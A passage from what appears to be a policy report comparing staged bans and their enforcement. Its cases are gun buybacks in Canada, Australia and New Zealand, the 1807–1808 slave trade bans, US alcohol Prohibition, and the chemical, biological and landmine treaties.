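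Much of the disagreement arises because researchers have to guess what would have happened without the reforms. Suppose there were 100 deaths a year when the reforms began, and deaths had been falling by 3% a year. At that rate, there would be about 74 deaths a year after ten years. If deaths fell by 6% a year instead, there would be about 54. A before-and-after study counts the difference as an effect of the reforms, although something else, such as better treatment for depression, may have sped up the decline. Gun homicides were also rare enough that ordinary variation from year to year could hide a real effect.

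Comparing states avoids part of this problem, since a national change in mental health care should affect all of them. But Australia has only six states and two territories, so a few of them can largely determine the result. People in Tasmania, for example, surrendered guns at an unusually high rate, and the massacre also happened there.

The evidence of an effect is stronger for gun suicide than for homicide. But most of these studies tested the buyback, licensing and registration together, so they can't show what the ownership ban did by itself.

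### Canada since 2020

On 1 May 2020 Canada banned more than 1,500 models of rifles and other firearms, according to the Western Standard's *Carney defends gun grab program on National Day Against Gun Violence*. It has since extended the list to about 2,500. The ban covered sale and ownership from the first day, but an amnesty protected people who already owned the guns, so in practice Canada has had a supply ban with the ownership ban on hold.

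The amnesty was due to end on 30 April 2022, but the government extended it to October 2023, then October 2025, then 30 October 2026. In June 2026 it extended the amnesty a fourth time, until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on a challenge to the 2020 ban, according to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). The government expects the ruling in 2027. If the court upholds the ban, the ban on ownership will probably take effect seven to eight years after it was announced.

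The buyback for individuals did not open until 19 January 2026. Owners had until 31 March to declare their guns, and the government set aside nearly C$250 million to pay for an estimated 136,000 of them, according to Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026). Owners declared a little over 68,000, about half the estimated total. That estimate is uncertain because Canada scrapped its register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, and many of the banned models had been in that category.

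Owners who declare a gun have only promised to hand it in. PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), a review by a Canadian gun control group, says that the buyback for individuals ended in October 2026 without a published count of the guns collected. It adds that provincial laws kept the programme out of Alberta and Saskatchewan, where owners had declared about 8,600 guns.

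The government has not made clear whether the programme is over. In a reply to Parliament on 18 November, it said it would report the results "at the Program's conclusion", according to *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected*, an article by Gunn Reid for Rebel News, a conservative outlet opposed to the buyback. The reply also lists five provincial, municipal and police partners that agreed to take at most 12,836 guns in total. That is about a fifth of the guns declared outside Alberta and Saskatchewan, which leaves most of the collecting to the national police and mobile units.

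Payments give a rough idea of progress. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* found C$58.4 million in payments to individuals in a government disclosure. An earlier phase for businesses paid about C$1,800 a gun. At that price, the payments would cover about 32,000 guns, less than half of those declared. The true number could be quite different, because the disclosure does not give the period it covers and individuals' guns may have been worth more or less.

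Businesses seem to have been more willing to take part. They gave up more than 12,000 guns in the first phase and claimed compensation for more than 61,900 in the second. They could no longer sell these guns in Canada, so they had a good reason to take the money.

### How long should the gap be?

| Country | Ban announced or begun | End of buyback or amnesty | Gap | Guns surrendered or altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
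| New Zealand | 21 March 2019 | 20 December 2019 | 9 months | 61,332 |
| Australia | 10 May 1996 | September 1997 | about 17 months | about 650,000 |
| Canada | 1 May 2020 | 90 days after a ruling expected in 2027 | about 7 to 8 years | not published; individuals declared over 68,000 |

A gap between the two bans is clearly useful, and even nine months was tight for New Zealand. Owners could not have their guns altered until mid-September, halfway through the buyback, because the police first had to find and approve gunsmiths. In February 2020 the police were still processing 144 of 517 dealers' claims. Without the amnesty, these owners and dealers would have been breaking the law while they waited.

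Canada's much longer gap gave owners little more time to claim compensation. They waited almost six years for the buyback and then had about ten weeks to declare their guns. Each extension also made the next deadline less believable. On the day the old amnesty would have ended, Wilson (2026) told members of the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, an owners' group, in *REMINDER* that they could let the date pass "without worry". Owners who had ignored every deadline since 2022 had lost, at most, the chance of compensation.

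A long gap also gives opponents time to organise. Several provinces resisted Canada's buyback, and the legal challenge reached the Supreme Court before the ownership ban took effect. PolySeSouvient blames the low number of declarations on provincial obstruction and misinformation from the gun lobby.

The government had a fair reason for the latest extension. Public safety minister Gary Anandasangaree said it was "out of respect for the court" and for gun owners, according to Narcity's *Ottawa extends amnesty for owners of banned firearms*. If the court struck down the ban after owners had destroyed their guns, nobody could give the guns back. The extension does leave very dangerous weapons in private hands for many more months, as critics replied, but the ban on selling them still applies, so the delay shouldn't add many more.

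Three countries are too few to show that the long gap caused Canada's trouble. New Zealand's Parliament was almost unanimous and acted within weeks of a massacre. Canada's parties were divided from the start, and a shorter timetable might only have made the court case come sooner. Still, the delay gave Canadian owners good reason to doubt that the second step would come. A government that can choose its timetable should probably have the buyback ready soon after the supply ban and give owners months to comply, with extra time only for those who have already applied.

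New South Wales could have the same problem. Owners there do not yet know the final exemptions, and the conservative opposition has promised to abolish the limits for farmers and sport shooters if it wins the next election. Some owners may wait for the result before giving up a gun.

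## Supply bans that started without a working enforcement body

Police could enforce the gun bans in New Zealand, Australia and Canada from the first day, even where the buyback ran late. Some supply bans have begun with much less enforcement capacity. A few of these still worked fairly well, mostly where the suppliers were few and visible and an existing official, often a customs officer, could already seize ships or goods. Harsh penalties made little difference where nobody was looking for breaches.

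### What can be missing

The lack of an agency whose main job is to enforce the ban is probably the least serious gap. Ordinary police enforced the XL Bully ban, and customs officers can add another item to the things they already look for.

Lacking powers and penalties is worse, because officials can see a breach and be unable to act. The European Union accepted this for a time when its first bans on certain uses of AI took effect before the fines for breaking them.

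Some bans have penalties but no way to detect violations. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. American officials had a similar problem with imported gun magazines in the 1990s, because they could not tell old ones from new ones.

A government can also have an agency, powers and a way to find breaches, but too few staff to make much use of them.

A simple sum helps to compare these gaps. Suppose a smuggler makes a profit of G when a voyage succeeds and loses L when the authorities catch it, and the chance of getting caught is p. The voyage pays on average when

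(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the chance of capture is 50%, a smuggler breaks even when the profit from success equals the loss from being caught. At 25%, the break-even profit is a third of the loss, and at 5% it is a nineteenth. Higher penalties increase the loss, but a fine cannot take more than the smuggler owns, and no penalty deters anyone if there is no chance of capture.

### The slave trade

The laws against the Atlantic slave trade are the longest-running example of a supply ban with weak enforcement. "Supply" here means the capture, shipping and sale of people. Every breach of the ban put more people into slavery, and the "existing stock" that lawmakers left with its owners was people who remained enslaved. The comparison with guns and dogs covers only how the laws worked.

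*The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century*, by Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, reports that about four million enslaved people lived in the Americas just before Britain and the United States banned the slave trade. Neither ban freed any of them, and slavery remained lawful in most British colonies until the 1830s and in the United States until 1865.

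### The American import ban of 1808

The US Constitution barred Congress from stopping the import of enslaved people before 1808, so traders had about 20 years' notice. The *Act Prohibiting Importation of Slaves* took effect on 1 January 1808. *An Act to prohibit the carrying on the Slave Trade* of 1794 had already forbidden the trade from the United States to foreign countries.

The 1807 Act set severe penalties. Anyone who fitted out a slave ship owed $20,000, half of which went to whoever sued, and the government could confiscate the ship. Anyone who brought captives into the country and sold them faced five to ten years in prison. Anyone who knowingly bought a smuggled captive owed $800.

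Congress also tried to make smuggled people traceable. Traders could still lawfully carry enslaved people by sea from one American port to another, which gave smugglers cover. The Act therefore required ships of 40 tons or more on these routes to carry a list of every enslaved person aboard, with name, sex, age and height. The captain had to swear that, as far as he knew, none of them had entered the country since the ban began. Customs officers certified the list at the port of departure and checked it on arrival. The Act required no such papers for people whom traders marched overland.

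The captives were the best witnesses to the crime because they could have said where they came from, but courts in the slave states did not let Black people testify against white people.

The Act lacked a force to look for smugglers at sea. It "authorized" the president to send armed ships "should he deem it expedient", but did not require him to. In January 1819 the House of Representatives asked for every instruction the navy had issued under the Act. The reply, Thompson's *Letter from the Secretary of the Navy*, contains eight documents. In the earliest, from January 1811, three years after the ban began, the navy secretary complained that smugglers had broken the law "in frequent instances" near St. Marys, Georgia, since the navy withdrew its gunboats. The next instruction came in July 1817, after a rebel officer had occupied Amelia Island, close to the Georgia coast.

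The Act also did little for the people it was supposed to keep out of slavery. Smugglers had no legal right to the people they brought in, but Congress let each state decide what happened to these captives and exempted sales under state rules from the penalties. A state could therefore take captives from a smuggler and sell them into slavery.

The U.S. Congress filled some of these gaps on 3 March 1819, eleven years after the ban began. It allowed the president to send warships to the African coast and set aside $100,000 for the work. Naval crews had been entitled since 1808 to half the proceeds of any slave ship they seized, and they now also earned $25 for each captive they delivered to officials. Informers earned $50 for each captive officials took into custody, on top of their share of the fines, and the local federal prosecutor had to act on their reports. Control over what happened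 to rescued people passed from the states to the president, who could send them out of the country.

Imports of enslaved people to the United States fell steeply after the 1808 ban, even though enforcement was weak. About 40,000 people were brought from Africa in the eight years before the ban, and smugglers brought in less than a fifth of that number between 1808 and 1861, according to Schlager Group's *Act to Prohibit the Importation of Slaves*. The annual number fell from about 5,000 to 150 at most, a drop of 97%.

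The true fall was probably smaller, because smugglers hid their voyages and because trade was unusually heavy just before the ban. The SlaveVoyages database *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* records 109,545 captives carried on American ships between 1801 and 1825, more than in any earlier quarter-century. The trade was lawful for only the first seven of those years. Traders seem to have rushed to beat the deadline, much as gun makers did in 1994, although some of these voyages took place illegally after 1807.

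American slaveholders also relied on a domestic slave trade and on population growth (Eltis, 2007, *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*). The law made the children of enslaved mothers slaves from birth. About a third of the four million enslaved people in the Americas lived on the North American mainland before the bans, and by the 1860 census the United States alone had almost four million. The import ban didn't shrink slavery. Slaveholders who sold people to other states even had a reason to support the ban, because it kept out competition.

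### The British ban of 1807

The UK Parliament's *An Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade* banned the British slave trade from 1 May 1807. A ship that had lawfully left Britain by that day could complete its voyage if it landed its captives in the West Indies by 1 March 1808. This grace period protected the traders, and their captives were enslaved because of it, whereas grace periods usually protect people who acted in good faith.

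Traders owed £100 for each captive, and half of it went to the informer who sued. The Act also banned insurance for slaving voyages, and an insurer who broke this rule owed £100 plus three times the premium. The insurance ban was a clever way to reach a trade thousands of miles away, because it put pressure on businesses in British ports.

The British Act paid naval crews for each captive they rescued, which American law did not do until 1819. A crew that seized a ship for breaking the Act earned £20 for each man, £15 for each woman and £5 for each child under 14, provided the captives reached officials in good health. For a ship carrying 100 men, 50 women and 50 children, the crew would earn £3,000 and the traders could be fined up to £20,000.

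A reward per captive gives a naval captain some reason to let a slave ship load before seizing it. Many captains may have done this, but Domingues da Silva and colleagues found that only one in three of the slave ships that navies intercepted had captives aboard.

Britain at first sent only two ships to patrol the West African coast, in 1808, according to a history magazine on Zinio. By 1811 Parliament had admitted that enforcement was not working. The preamble of the UK Parliament's *An Act for rendering more effectual an Act* says that slave traders were "not deterred" by the fines and that slave ships could safely stay on the African coast for lack of customs officers and warships.

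The 1811 Act dealt with both problems. It made slave trading a felony, punishable by up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony or three to five years' hard labour. Governors of British settlements in Africa gained the power to seize slave ships and to authorise others to do so. Ordinary sailors on slave ships risked up to two years in prison, but escaped punishment if they informed on the owner or officers within three months of reaching port.

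Even these penalties took effect in steps. They applied to ships leaving Britain after 1 June 1811, but to acts in the most distant places, such as Australia, only after 1 May 1812, presumably because Parliament allowed for the months that news took to arrive by sail.

### How many people traders carried after 1807

SlaveVoyages estimates the number of people that ships under each flag carried away from Africa. Its totals also include smaller numbers on Dutch, Danish and Baltic ships.

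| Flag | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 | From 1851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 283,959 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 109,545 | 1,850 | 476 |
| France | 135,815 | 68,074 | 0 |
| Spain and Uruguay | 168,087 | 400,728 | 215,824 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 1,160,601 | 1,299,969 | 9,309 |
| All flags | 1,876,992 | 1,770,978 | 225,609 |

These periods do not start in 1808, so the total for the years after the bans can only be a rough estimate. Traders carried about 2.0 million people from 1826 onwards. Excluding British and American ships, which did most of their trade before 1808, they carried about 1.48 million in 1801–1825. If those voyages were spread evenly, about 1.07 million of these people were carried from 1808 to 1825. The total is then about three million, or a quarter of everyone whom traders shipped across the Atlantic in over three centuries.

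The British and American rows understate both countries' involvement in the slave trade, so the British ban looks like a complete success and the American one nearly so. British and American merchants kept supplying foreign slave traders with ships and with goods to exchange for captives, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative. The US government refused to let other navies search American ships, so a large part of the illegal trade sailed under the American flag. SlaveVoyages lists only 2,326 captives under that flag after 1825, perhaps because its researchers assigned many of these voyages to the traders' own countries.

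Foreign ships were the larger problem for the British navy, which needed a treaty with each country to police that country's slave ships in peacetime. Parliament put treaties with Spain and Portugal into effect in 1818, as pdavis.nl's *Acts of Parliament on slavery and the slave trade* records, and three other countries eventually signed similar ones. Courts with judges from both countries decided whether a captured ship was a slaver. These courts freed close to half of all captives whom navies and governments rescued, and British admiralty courts freed a slightly smaller share. Portugal refused to ban all its slave trading at once, so most of the traffic south of the equator stayed lawful for years and the navy could not legally stop it.

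Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate that all countries' navies together stopped fewer than a quarter of slaving voyages and rescued only about 6% of the people carried from Africa. The share rescued roughly doubles if the count excludes voyages that were still lawful. It also omits people who were spared because a navy stopped a ship before it loaded, though traders could often send another. At a one-in-four chance of capture, a trader would break even if a successful voyage earned a third of what a captured one lost. Many traders evidently accepted that risk, and Eltis notes that slave prices reached record levels in the trade's last years.

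Britain paid heavily for this result. By the 1840s it was using a tenth of its naval resources against the trade.

### What happened to the people whom navies rescued

Courts declared about 214,000 people free between 1808 and 1896, including some from the Indian Ocean trade, according to *Liberated Africans*. Perhaps 75,000 of them settled in Sierra Leone, the British colony in West Africa where the busiest courts sat.

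Rescued people were often not fully free. The 1807 Act allowed officials to enlist them in the British army or navy, or bind them to an employer as apprentices for up to 14 years, without their consent. It also denied pensions to those who became soldiers.

The voyage to court was dangerous too. Liverpool University Press's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* (2020) describes how dysentery, smallpox and fever continued to spread on overcrowded ships after the navy took control. Domingues da Silva and colleagues found that death and illness were about as common on captured ships as on those that reached the slave markets. People whom officials settled in the Americas led lives similar to those of enslaved people there. In Sierra Leone, the outcome was closer to what the freed people wanted, and some left for their home countries.

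### Why the trade to Brazil ended

Brazil is the clearest case of a ban that went mostly unenforced. It outlawed the import of enslaved people in 1831 but made little effort to stop the trade for almost 20 years. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative reports that imports to Brazil and Cuba rose above their level before abolition.

At the end of 1850, Brazilian authorities began arresting slave traders. The whole Atlantic trade soon fell to levels not seen for two centuries, according to Eltis. SlaveVoyages estimates that Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried 1.3 million captives in 1826–1850 and about 9,300 afterwards. The last known voyage, to Cuba, ended in 1867.

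Decades of patrols had caught only a small minority of slave ships on a large ocean. Arrests on land caught traders where they landed and sold their captives. The patrols may still have contributed, because Britain put heavy pressure on Brazil to act. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative argues that suppression worked only once changing opinion in the importing regions added to outside pressure.

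### Emancipation and compensation

Britain outlawed slave ownership in 1833, 26 years after it outlawed the slave trade. The UK Parliament's *Act for the Abolition of Slavery throughout the British Colonies* set out to free the people still enslaved in the colonies and to pay their owners "a reasonable compensation". The owners received £20 million, and the people they had enslaved received nothing.

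The law freed young children when it took effect on 1 August 1834. Other enslaved people became "apprentices" and had to keep working for their former owners without pay for most of the week. Parliament planned to end this after four years for some and six for others, but the colonies ended it for everyone on 1 August 1838. The purpose stated in the preamble was to promote industry and good conduct among those freed, but in practice their unpaid labour was part of the owners' compensation.

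The procedure resembles that of the gun buybacks, with a supply ban first, then notice, payment and a deadline for ending ownership. Compensation probably made slaveholders and their allies in Parliament more willing to accept the law. But unlike gun owners, slaveholders were paid to give up control over people who should never have been property. The case shows that paying owners can get a possession ban passed, and also that the payment can go to the people who did the harm.

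### American alcohol prohibition, 1920 to 1933

From January 1920, the US Constitution banned making, selling, transporting or importing alcoholic drinks. Lawmakers never went on to ban possession, so people could still drink and keep liquor at home for themselves and their guests. The ban began a year after the states ratified it, which gave people with money and storage space time to stock up.

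This time the government created a dedicated agency, the Prohibition Unit in the Treasury. It started with about 1,500 agents in a country of 106 million people, or one for every 70,000. State and city police could also enforce the ban, but some tried much harder than others.

Official sales figures stopped when Prohibition made alcohol sales illegal, so economists have had to estimate how much people drank. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime that tend to rise and fall with drinking, such as deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and arrests for drunkenness. The method relies on years when both drinking and its effects were recorded. Suppose a 10% drop in drinking went with a 5% drop in cirrhosis deaths in those years. If cirrhosis deaths then fell by 20% under Prohibition, drinking probably fell by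 about 40%.

Miron and Zwiebel estimated that drinking during Prohibition fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose within several years to 60–70%. It barely changed right after repeal and returned to its old level over about the next decade. If they are right, the ban worked best at the start, when its new enforcement agency had the least experience.

A likely explanation is that lawful suppliers stopped first. Breweries, distilleries and saloons had known addresses, and they had licences and property to lose. Bootleggers needed time to build secret distilleries, set up smuggling routes and find customers, and by then a small agency had far more places to search.

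But the statistics behind these estimates have several weaknesses. Cirrhosis deaths fall soon after people stop drinking, because the liver partly heals, but may take years or decades to rise when people start again. Cirrhosis deaths could therefore make the later recovery in drinking look slower than it was. Arrests also depend on how strict the police are and whether people drink in the street or at home. Bootleg liquor was sometimes poisonous, so deaths could rise without an increase in drinking.

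The effects of Prohibition are also hard to separate from those of earlier trends and restrictions. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, note that cirrhosis deaths were already falling before 1920, perhaps partly because of earlier federal restrictions. They estimate that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10% to 20% and that state bans had little effect.

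Miron (1999) goes further in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluding that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggests that drinkers may not have cared much about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that illegal sellers may have kept prices down by avoiding taxes and regulations. He finds some support for the last explanation.

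The evidence on prices is mixed. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700%, brandy by 433% and spirits by 270%. Cato, a think tank that opposes prohibition, took these figures from Irving Fisher, an economist who supported it. Cato argues that sellers moved from beer to spirits because a bottle of whiskey is easier to hide than the same amount of alcohol in beer. Even if total drinking fell, the ban may have pushed people towards stronger drink.

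The early fall in drinking is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. The later estimates make it hard to attribute all of the fall to Prohibition.

### When a supply ban holds early

| Ban | Powers and penalties at the start | Who looked for breaches | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1807 | Fines and seizure of ships; transportation or hard labour only from 1811 | Customs officers, informers and a small naval patrol | British ships left the trade, but foreign ships continued |
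| United States, 1808 | Fines, prison and seizure of ships | Customs officers, informers and occasional gunboats | Imports fell by up to 97% |
| Brazil, 1831 | Penalties on paper | Almost nobody until 1850 | Imports rose, then collapsed after arrests began |
| United States, 1920 | Fines and prison | About 1,500 agents, and local police | Drinking probably fell at first, then partly recovered |

Having few, visible suppliers seems to help these bans the most. Lawful slave traders were fairly easy to identify because they used known ports and needed crews, insurers and large ships. Breweries were even easier to identify. This advantage fades if hidden suppliers can replace the visible ones, as bootleggers did within a few years. The American ban on slave imports may have lasted better than Prohibition partly because a slave trader needed an ocean-going ship, while a bootlegger needed only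 a still.

Existing officials can enforce a ban from the first day if the law gives them the power. American customs officers already inspected ships in 1808, and the new lists of enslaved passengers fitted into that work. British governors in Africa were already in place in 1807 but could not seize slave ships until Parliament gave them the power in 1811. That took one clause, which was much quicker than building a new agency. Legal powers are not enough if the authorities choose not to use them, as happened in Brazil.

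Rewards for informers are cheap and need little preparation, since they can be paid out of the fines. The 1811 Act probably had the best design, because it threatened sailors with prison but spared those who gave evidence against their employers. The evidence that rewards worked is weak, however, because the laws show what informers could earn but not how many came forward. Rewards are also less useful when everyone who knows about a sale wants it to go ahead, as a drinker and a bootlegger usually do.

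Enforcement is also easier when officials can tell a lawful item from an unlawful one. The registers used to freeze the number of American machine guns worked well for this, but officials could not make the distinction with unmarked imported magazines. The shipping lists of 1807 were an early attempt to make it for enslaved people, but they relied on the oath of a captain who might be a smuggler himself. Under Prohibition, officials rarely had to tell legal whiskey from illegal whiskey because nearly all sales were banned, but whiskey was easy to hide.

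These conditions mainly help a government control its own suppliers. They did not stop Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships from carrying enslaved people whom British ships no longer carried. Britain needed treaties to act against those ships, and the importing countries eventually closed the markets. Demand also matters. American planters could turn to a domestic slave trade, while American drinkers had no lawful substitute for alcohol. This may explain as much of the difference between the two American bans as anything in the laws.

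## International treaties that banned weapons and chemicals in steps

The British navy could not freely stop foreign slave ships until the ships' governments signed treaties with Britain. A treaty extends a ban across borders, but no world police force enforces it, so its success depends largely on whether the parties can detect cheating. Governments have used treaties to ban chemical weapons, biological weapons, landmines and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, taking steps in a different order each time. Some draft AI treaties cite these agreements as models.

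### Gas and germs: a ban on use alone

The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which took effect on 8 February 1928, banned the use of poison gas and "bacteriological" methods in war. It did not limit acquiring or stockpiling these weapons, and 146 states had joined by April 2025 (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

According to the online collection *Primary Documents*, the United States and Japan had not ratified the protocol before the Second World War, and Britain kept the right to set it aside if an enemy broke it. Many other countries made similar reservations, so for them the protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first.

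Several governments used gas anyway. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used it in China from 1937, and Iraq used it against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks during the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefields of Europe. The countries that used gas were attacking people who had little or no ability to respond with gas, so fear of retaliation probably restrained governments more than the law did.

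If that's right, lawful stockpiles helped enforce the ban on use, at least between similarly armed states. A treaty that abolishes the stockpiles also removes the threat of retaliation in kind, so it needs another way to deter cheating.

*The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (The Trench, 2015) gives the protocol more credit, arguing that a worldwide ban on use had to come before other steps towards disarmament. The steps did happen in that order, but the next one came 47 years after the protocol.

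### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Each party promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification. Parties with existing stocks had nine months to destroy them or turn them to peaceful use.

The Biological Weapons Convention separates lawful from unlawful work by its purpose, because a laboratory may need live anthrax to test a vaccine. This makes cheating easy to disguise. The negotiators also did not set up an inspectorate. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now.

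The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official custodian governments, but it broke the convention. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. A team under the American biologist Matthew Meselson was not able to visit the city until 1992, when it mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along this line on 2 April 1979. The team estimated that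 the site had released less than a gram of spores, perhaps only a few milligrams.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992, about 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

From 1995, diplomats negotiated an addition to the convention that would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its officials said the draft would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American defence research. That December the parties failed to agree on how to continue, and the talks collapsed.

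Suppose a country hides weapons work in one of 1,000 ordinary laboratories, and inspectors visit 50 at random each year. They have a 5% chance of visiting the right one in any year and about a 40% chance over ten years. Even then, they might mistake the work for vaccine research. As the Americans said, a government could not stake its safety on such odds. Supporters of the draft could answer that the odds of discovery without inspectors were close to zero, and that a country expecting visits would have to falsify records and coach its staff for years.

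The UN inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War offer evidence to both supporters and critics of verification. The inspectors got Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons, but only in 1995, even though they had far wider powers than the 2001 draft protocol would have given anyone. The Biological Weapons Convention still has only a tiny support office, although its parties set up a working group in 2022 to look at verification again.

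### The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban with inspectors

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. According to Israel National News, it forbids members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also restricts precursors, the chemicals used to make them. Chemistry World's *World’s declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job* reports that members had to destroy the stocks they held.

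This time the negotiators created a verification body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Member countries declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations on site. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

| Treaty | What it bans | Time allowed for destroying stocks | Who checks |
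|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use in war | No duty to destroy | No standing body |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making, keeping and transferring | 9 months | No standing body |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The same acts, and use | 10 years, or 15 with an extension | OPCW inspectors |

The Chemical Weapons Convention required countries to destroy their chemical weapons in stages set by quantity. For the most dangerous weapons, a country had to destroy 1% of its stock within three years of the convention taking effect, 20% within five, 45% within seven and the rest within ten. The small first step let a country show that its destruction plant worked before it had to destroy most of its stock.

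Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and Russia and the United States held more than 90% of them. Both missed even the extended deadline of 2012. Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW confirmed the same day that all declared stocks had been destroyed (OPCW, 2023). The American effort took more than 30 years, according to VOA.

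The eleven-year overrun caused little alarm because inspectors were at the plants and could see the stock shrinking. Without inspectors, other governments would have had trouble telling whether a country was running late or cheating.

Inspectors can only confirm the destruction of weapons that a country declares or that they find themselves. Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* reports that some states are believed to keep secret reserves. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, a Russian nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied responsibility.

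### Chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria had then joined the Geneva Protocol but not the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks Syria joined the convention, and it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had carried the last of these out of the country by June 2014.

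The attacks continued. International investigators found that the Syrian government used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They later found that its air force dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Countries may lawfully hold chlorine because it is an industrial chemical, so removing Syria's declared stock could not have prevented the Douma attack. The sarin attack was a worse failure because Syria was supposed to have no sarin.

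For years, OPCW staff reported gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration and refused to accept it as complete. But Russia used its veto to protect Syria at the Security Council, and in 2017 it blocked the renewal of the team that had been assigning blame for chemical attacks. OPCW members gave that job to their own organisation the following year, and in 2021 they took away Syria's vote. The United States launched air strikes in 2017 and 2018 in response to two of the attacks, but the Syrian government still held chemicals afterwards.

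After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors in, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine. The inspectors had been right to doubt Syria's declaration, but for over a decade they had been unable to get to the weapons.

### Why the two conventions are not a clean experiment

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not, but the treaties also differ in several other ways that could explain much of the gap in their results. Member states destroyed 72,000 tonnes of weapons under the chemical convention, while a member of the biological convention ran a vast secret weapons programme.

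The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War and ran its weapons programme behind closed borders. If the convention had provided for inspectors when it took effect in 1975, Soviet officials might have led them around harmless buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Russia was poor and accepted foreign money to help destroy its stocks. It might have achieved a good deal even without inspectors.

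Chemical weapons are also easier to detect than biological ones. Armies need them by the tonne, which requires plants and depots that inspectors can find, while a biological programme can destroy its stock and grow a new one from a small sample. A chemical attack kills people within minutes or hours and leaves residues in soil and blood, whereas a germ attack may look like a natural outbreak. Soviet officials claimed that the outbreak at Sverdlovsk was natural.

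Success is also measured differently across these treaties. OPCW inspectors have counted the chemical weapons that countries destroyed, but nobody keeps a similar count for biological weapons, so more countries may have obeyed the Biological Weapons Convention than anyone can show.

The inspectors most clearly helped where governments were willing to disarm. They let Russia and the United States disarm together, each knowing that the other was doing so. The evidence that inspectors stop a government determined to cheat is much weaker, and the case of Syria counts against it.

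### The Mine Ban Treaty: one date for the acts, later dates for the stock

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, outlaws making, using, storing and transferring these mines (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

The treaty gives countries more time for harder tasks. A country must stop using, making and transferring mines as soon as the treaty binds it, since this mainly requires not doing things in the future. It must destroy its stockpile within four years, apart from a few mines kept for training. It must clear mined land within ten years, but can ask for more time to do so.

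Stockpile destruction has mostly gone well. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, although a few countries, including Ukraine, missed the four-year deadline. Clearance has been slower because teams must search the ground metre by metre, often without maps showing where soldiers laid the mines. Cambodia was due to finish by 2010 but obtained an extension to 2020, then another to 2025. An extension does less harm here than in the Canadian gun amnesty, because the country is still bound not to lay new mines and has strong reasons to make its fields usable again.

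The Mine Ban Treaty has no inspection body. Parties report on their own progress, and campaign groups check the reports and publish an annual survey, *Landmine Monitor*. This has worked reasonably well among governments that want to comply. Russia, China and the United States never joined, so the treaty does not bind them.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led some of its neighbours to reconsider the treaty banning landmines. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving it, saying that threats to NATO members next to Russia and Belarus had grown (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland also moved to leave. Earlier that month, Lithuania had become the first country to leave the treaty banning cluster munitions.

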